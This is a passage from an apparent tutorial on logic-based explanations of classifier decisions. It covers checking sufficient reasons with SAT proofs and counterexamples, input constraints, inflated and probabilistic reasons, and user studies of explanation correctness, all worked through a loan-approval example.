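If the term explains one applicant's decision, it must also agree with that applicant's values.

Checking a reason with ten literals takes one proof and ten counterexamples, one for each literal. The deletion loop already finds the counterexamples, because it keeps a literal only after the solver has returned one, so a program can save them without extra solver calls. They remain valid as the set shrinks, since an input that satisfies a set of literals also satisfies any subset of it.

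Anyone can check the examples by running the classifier. The answer "unsatisfiable" is harder to check, so many SAT solvers can write a *proof log*, a list of the clauses they derived in reaching a contradiction. The log for yz is short. The clauses y and (¬x ∨ ¬y) imply ¬x, while z and (x ∨ ¬z) imply x, contradicting ¬x. A separate program, much simpler than the solver, can confirm each step.

Solvers make mistakes. *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging* describes 100 hours of automated tests that exposed previously unknown failures in almost all of 43 MaxSAT solvers, from crashes to incorrect bounds on the optimum. Three solvers that produce certificates also failed. The method for boosted trees relies on such bounds, so if a solver wrongly reports that no other class can reach the predicted class's score, the explainer drops a feature that matters.

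The explainer built around the solver can also have bugs, and Marques-Silva warns that formal guarantees only matter if someone checks the implementation. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), work on certifying explanations had until then focused on monotonic classifiers, whose output can move in only one direction as a feature increases.

A checker must also use the same kind of literal as the explainer. PyXAI's developers attribute most of the errors that another group reported in the tool, apart from the mishandled ties, to a difference in definitions. In their age example, a checker that expects exact values rejects "over 5 and B false", which is minimal for threshold conditions. The developers defend thresholds with the case of a model that decides who may receive a medication. A doctor who knows that children must not have it may accept "age = 25" as a reason, but will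 notice that "over 5" is wrong.

### What the check covers

The proof applies only to the encoded model, which may differ from the deployed program. The counterexamples are stronger evidence in one respect, because running them on the deployed program can show that every literal in the term is necessary. One can also test sufficiency by running the program on random inputs that match the term. This may reveal an encoding error but can't rule one out, unless there are few enough matching inputs to try them all.

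This evidence doesn't concern the training data or causes outside the model. If the bank's records contained wrong labels, yz could correctly explain a decision made by a bad rule. The fact that a high income and a guarantor together ensure approval also doesn't show that either makes people repay their loans.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the model's confidence, as *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out. In the earlier naive Bayes example, x and y each add or subtract 2 and z adds or subtracts 1. The term xz guarantees a "yes", but the total is 1 if y is false, which gives "yes" a probability of 67%, and 5 if y is true, which gives it 97%.

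### Inputs that cannot occur

A solver considers every combination of feature values, including ones that no applicant can have. Suppose employed applicants never have a guarantor on record, so applicants 101 and 111 cannot occur. Among the other six, everyone with a guarantor gets the loan, so z alone is a sufficient reason. The rule then has two prime implicants, z and xy, instead of three.

Adding the hard clause (¬x ∨ ¬z) to the solver's formula enforces the constraint. With z fixed to true, this clause forces x to be false. An applicant with a guarantor and no job always gets the loan, so the test for z is unsatisfiable. On a compiled diagram, Liem and Dubslaff's filters can apply the constraint.

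Without the constraint, the reasons are still correct but longer than necessary. In an example from *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, a model offers a student an interview for taking courses P and A but not L. Since A requires P, the reason doesn't need to include P.

Ignoring the constraint is a bigger problem for contrastive explanations, because they can then describe impossible changes. For applicant 011, {x, y} is a contrastive explanation if we ignore the constraint, since gaining a job and losing the high income gives applicant 101, who is refused. The constraint rules out 101, and the only contrastive explanation is then {z}, losing the guarantor.

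Someone has to supply the constraints. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extract them from the training data as if-then rules, such as "if the relationship is *husband*, then the status is *married*". They kept rules with at most five literals, on average about 1,960 per dataset. The table shows the average number of features in the smallest sufficient reason, before and after adding the rules:

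| Dataset | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| compas | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

The rules also made the reasons faster to compute. Contrastive explanations became longer, for example from 1.10 to 2.13 features for boosted trees on the adult dataset, because a realistic change often involves several features at once.

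The extracted rules held for just over 99% of unseen rows on average, so they have exceptions. For example, the bank refuses an employed applicant who does have a guarantor but lacks a high income, even though z was supposed to be enough for approval. Yu and colleagues therefore report which rules an explanation depends on. Their program applies the deletion loop to the rules, removing them one at a time and keeping only those the explanation needs.

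One example shows why readers need this list. In a sample of six people, every man whose relationship is "not in family" is separated, so the program can drop marital status from an explanation. Outside the sample, such a man may never have married, so a reader who sees the rule can reject it.

### When constraints create bad reasons

Adding constraints can also produce new reasons that are poor explanations. Yu and colleagues take a majority vote of three features a, b and c, and assume that an input without c always has a and b. The input 110 gets a "yes". Under this assumption, "c is false" is a sufficient reason for the "yes", even though it is a vote against, because it implies that a and b are both true, which is enough for a majority.

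*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) calls such reasons superfluous and shows that there can be exponentially many. Suppose a model outputs the last of 21 features, and that this feature is true exactly when at least ten of the others are. If all 21 are true, the obvious reason is the last feature. But any ten of the other 20 also guarantee the same output, which adds 184,756 reasons.

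Their remedy compares the *coverage* of each reason, the set of possible inputs that fit it. It discards a reason if another covers all the same inputs and more. In the majority vote, "c is false" covers only the input 110. The reasons "a is true" and "b is true" each cover that input and two others, so the remedy keeps them and discards "c is false". In the example with 21 features, it keeps only the last feature.

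Testing whether a reason passes the filter is Π₂ᵖ-complete, the same level of difficulty as finding a shortest reason for an arbitrary formula. Cooper and Amgoud therefore also define versions that compare a reason only with the rows of a dataset. Finding a plain reason of this kind takes on the order of mn² steps for m rows and n features, or about 25 million steps for 10,000 rows and 50 features. This method needs no encoding, so it works for any model one can run.

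The drawback is that a dataset that happens to lack applicant 101 has the same effect as a rule that forbids this applicant, so z looks sufficient even though a real 101 could apply. Reasons for opposite answers can then apply to the same input. In Cooper and Amgoud's example, a classifier labels mice as mammals because they give milk and eagles as non-mammals because they lay eggs, but both reasons apply to the platypus. Exact sufficient reasons never conflict in this way.

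### Features with many values

A condition such as "income = high" rules out only one alternative if the feature is yes/no, but when a feature has many values, a plain sufficient reason doesn't show which other values would lead to the same decision. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) describes a patient, Susan, who is 55 or older, overweight and has blood type A. A classifier classifies her as susceptible to a disease, and her age together with blood type A is a sufficient reason for that decision. The decision would be the same with blood type B, so her age together with "blood type A or B" is a more informative reason, which Ji and Darwiche call a *general sufficient reason*.

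Contrastive explanations have the same weakness, as the random forests showed. Of the six ways to change both Susan's weight and her blood type, only some flip the decision. The general version of a contrastive explanation lists the values to avoid. In Susan's case, the decision flips if her weight changes from "over" to either other value and her blood type changes to O.

For numeric features, the corresponding repair is to give ranges. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, use a course whose final score is the larger of two numbers, a project mark and the weighted sum

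0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework

All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. For a student with 5 in the quiz and 8 in the project, these two marks are a sufficient reason for the B. The *inflated* reason is a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8. With 6.6 in the quiz and full marks in the exam and homework, the weighted sum is 8.98, just below the 9 needed for an A.

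To inflate a reason, the program goes through the reason's features one at a time. For a categorical feature, it tries adding each of the other values and keeps those that preserve the guarantee. For a numeric feature, it pushes the ends of the range outward step by step. Rocha Filho and colleagues replace these steps with an optimisation problem that finds the end of the range directly.

The order of the features matters here too. Suppose a bank approves when income plus savings is at least 100, and an applicant has 70 and 60. If the program widens income first, the result is an income of at least 40 and savings of at least 60. If it widens savings first, the result is an income of at least 70 and savings of at least 30. Both results are correct, but a reader who sees only the first may think that savings must be at least 60.

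Refused applicants usually want to know what to change, and a contrastive explanation answers this only if everything else stays the same. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) also identifies which features have to stay the same. For example, applicant 100 has a job but neither a high income nor a guarantor. With a high income, the applicant would become 110 and be approved. The sufficient reason for that approval is xy, where y is the feature that changed and x is the one that has to stay as it is. The advice is therefore to raise the income and keep the job, and the guarantor doesn't matter. In tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, such advice generally required no more changes than the suggestions of popular tools that propose a single alternative input, and it holds for a whole region of inputs.

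### Reasons too long or too numerous

A common objection is that people can't use even correct reasons. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, cite psychological research that people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once. On the karhunen dataset, a typical reason for a forest's decision had about 35 features.

Searching for a shortest reason and adding constraints both help keep reasons short. On the adult dataset, constraints brought the decision list's reasons below this limit. But sometimes the model depends on many features. If 11 votes out of 21 decide the outcome, any guaranteed reason has at least 11 features, so a shorter one would be false.

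Another objection is that a decision can have hundreds of equally valid reasons, so printing just one is arbitrary. One reply is to summarise all the reasons. Marques-Silva calls a feature *necessary* if it occurs in every reason and *relevant* if it occurs in at least one. For the loan applicant with x = y = z = 1, income is necessary, and the job and guarantor are relevant. For random forests, a specialised SAT-based method can decide whether a feature is relevant without listing all the reasons.

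Another way to summarise is to score each feature. The widely used tool SHAP does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. Marques-Silva cites proofs that the game SHAP uses can give misleading scores, and describes a replacement modelled on measures of voting power. It adds the features in every possible order and, in each order, credits the feature that makes the set sufficient. For the same applicant, the income completes the set in four of the six orders, and the job and the guarantor in one each, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The scores no longer show that the job and the guarantor can replace each other.

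### Reasons that usually hold

Some users would accept a reason that holds for 95% of matching inputs if it is much shorter. The δ-sufficient reasons introduced earlier allow this, but they have drawbacks beyond failing on the other 5%.

The percentage depends on how often the other features take each value. The earlier figure of 0.75 for the guarantor alone holds if half of applicants have a job and half have a high income, independently of each other. If instead 90% have a job and 20% have a high income, still independently, the figure drops to 0.28.

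Minimality becomes harder to define as well. A common compromise, which gives *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) its title, is to require only that no single feature can be removed without the probability falling below the threshold. Suppose a model outputs "yes" when two features agree, and each is independently true for 10% of inputs. For an input where both are true, fixing both guarantees a "yes", while fixing only one gives a probability of 10%. With a threshold of 80%, the pair therefore counts as locally minimal. But fixing neither feature also meets the threshold, with a probability of 82%, because both are usually false.

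Short probabilistic reasons for a single decision are also hard to compute. Koriche and Bounia list results showing that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a reason close in length to the shortest, for neural networks or even for decision trees. Like Bassan and colleagues, they instead study the global version introduced earlier, which averages over all inputs.

The score of a set of features is how often the decision stays the same when we draw a random input and then redraw every feature outside the set. For the loan rule, with each feature set by a coin toss, {x} scores 0.5 and {y} scores 0.625. Any two features score 0.75, and all three score 1. The job alone, {x}, scores no better than the empty set, although the decision tree tests it first.

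Bassan and colleagues use a greedy method, which always adds the feature that helps most, and compute the score on a fixed dataset. The size of the resulting set is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. Koriche and Bounia object that a dataset covers a tiny part of the input space, and that greedy selection misses features that help only in combination. Their algorithm looks for groups of features that affect the output jointly. When they hid such groups in artificial models, it found the best set in all 130 runs of one test, while the greedy method succeeded in 7 of 120 runs.

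On real data, the new algorithm had only a small advantage over the greedy method. For neural networks trained on nine datasets with 8 to 20 features, the new algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211. The greedy method's worst score was within 0.018 of the best possible. With five features allowed, the new algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes on the datasets reported in detail, while the greedy method took a fraction of a second.

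Neither method explains individual decisions, since a global set lists features without their values. Koriche and Bounia's scores also assume that the features are independent. For the compas data on repeat offenders, their best set of three is "age over 31", "more than two prior offences" and "age category under 25". Nobody can be both over 31 and under 25, but the random inputs used to compute the score include such cases.

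### Reasons that hold near the input

Distance-limited explanations give an exact guarantee, but only for inputs close to the one explained. They became the usual choice for neural networks because exact reasons over all inputs remained infeasible to compute. According to Marques-Silva, there has been no observable improvement in computing such exact reasons for neural networks since the first experiments in 2019.

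Under the loan rule, if at most one feature of applicant 111 may change, only losing the high income leads to a refusal. The set {y} is therefore a sufficient reason within this distance. It is shorter than xy and yz, but applicant 010, who also has a high income and differs from 111 in two features, is refused. The user chooses the distance, and this choice largely determines the result. At distance zero the empty set is sufficient, and at a distance that covers all inputs the sufficient reasons are the ordinary ones.

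If VeriX+ or FAME leaves the sky out of an explanation for an image, the network's answer stays the same when each sky pixel changes by up to ε. The answer may still change if the sky turns black. The lengths of two explanations are comparable only if both use the same ε. FaVeX (2025) and FAME (2026) made such explanations faster to compute on larger networks but did not extend the guarantee.

### What people learn from explanations

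Computational measures such as length and running time don't show whether anyone understands the model better. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review in which 97% of the papers stated that explanations serve users, although most included no user study.

Asking users whether they like an explanation is not enough to check it. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness. A study that compares a new method only with no explanation will therefore almost always favour the method.

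In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested understanding more directly by showing participants explanations of a simulated AI's decisions and then asking them to predict its decisions. The researchers varied how correct the explanations were. Fewer participants predicted well when the explanations were less correct, but even with fully correct explanations, only some did much better than chance. Some who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used.

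These explanations resembled feature scores, so the results apply only indirectly to sufficient reasons, which readers can misunderstand differently. The term xy guarantees approval for everyone who fits it but gives no information about anyone else. A reader who concludes that the bank refuses people without a job mistakes a sufficient condition for a necessary one. Applicant 001 has only a guarantor and still gets the loan.
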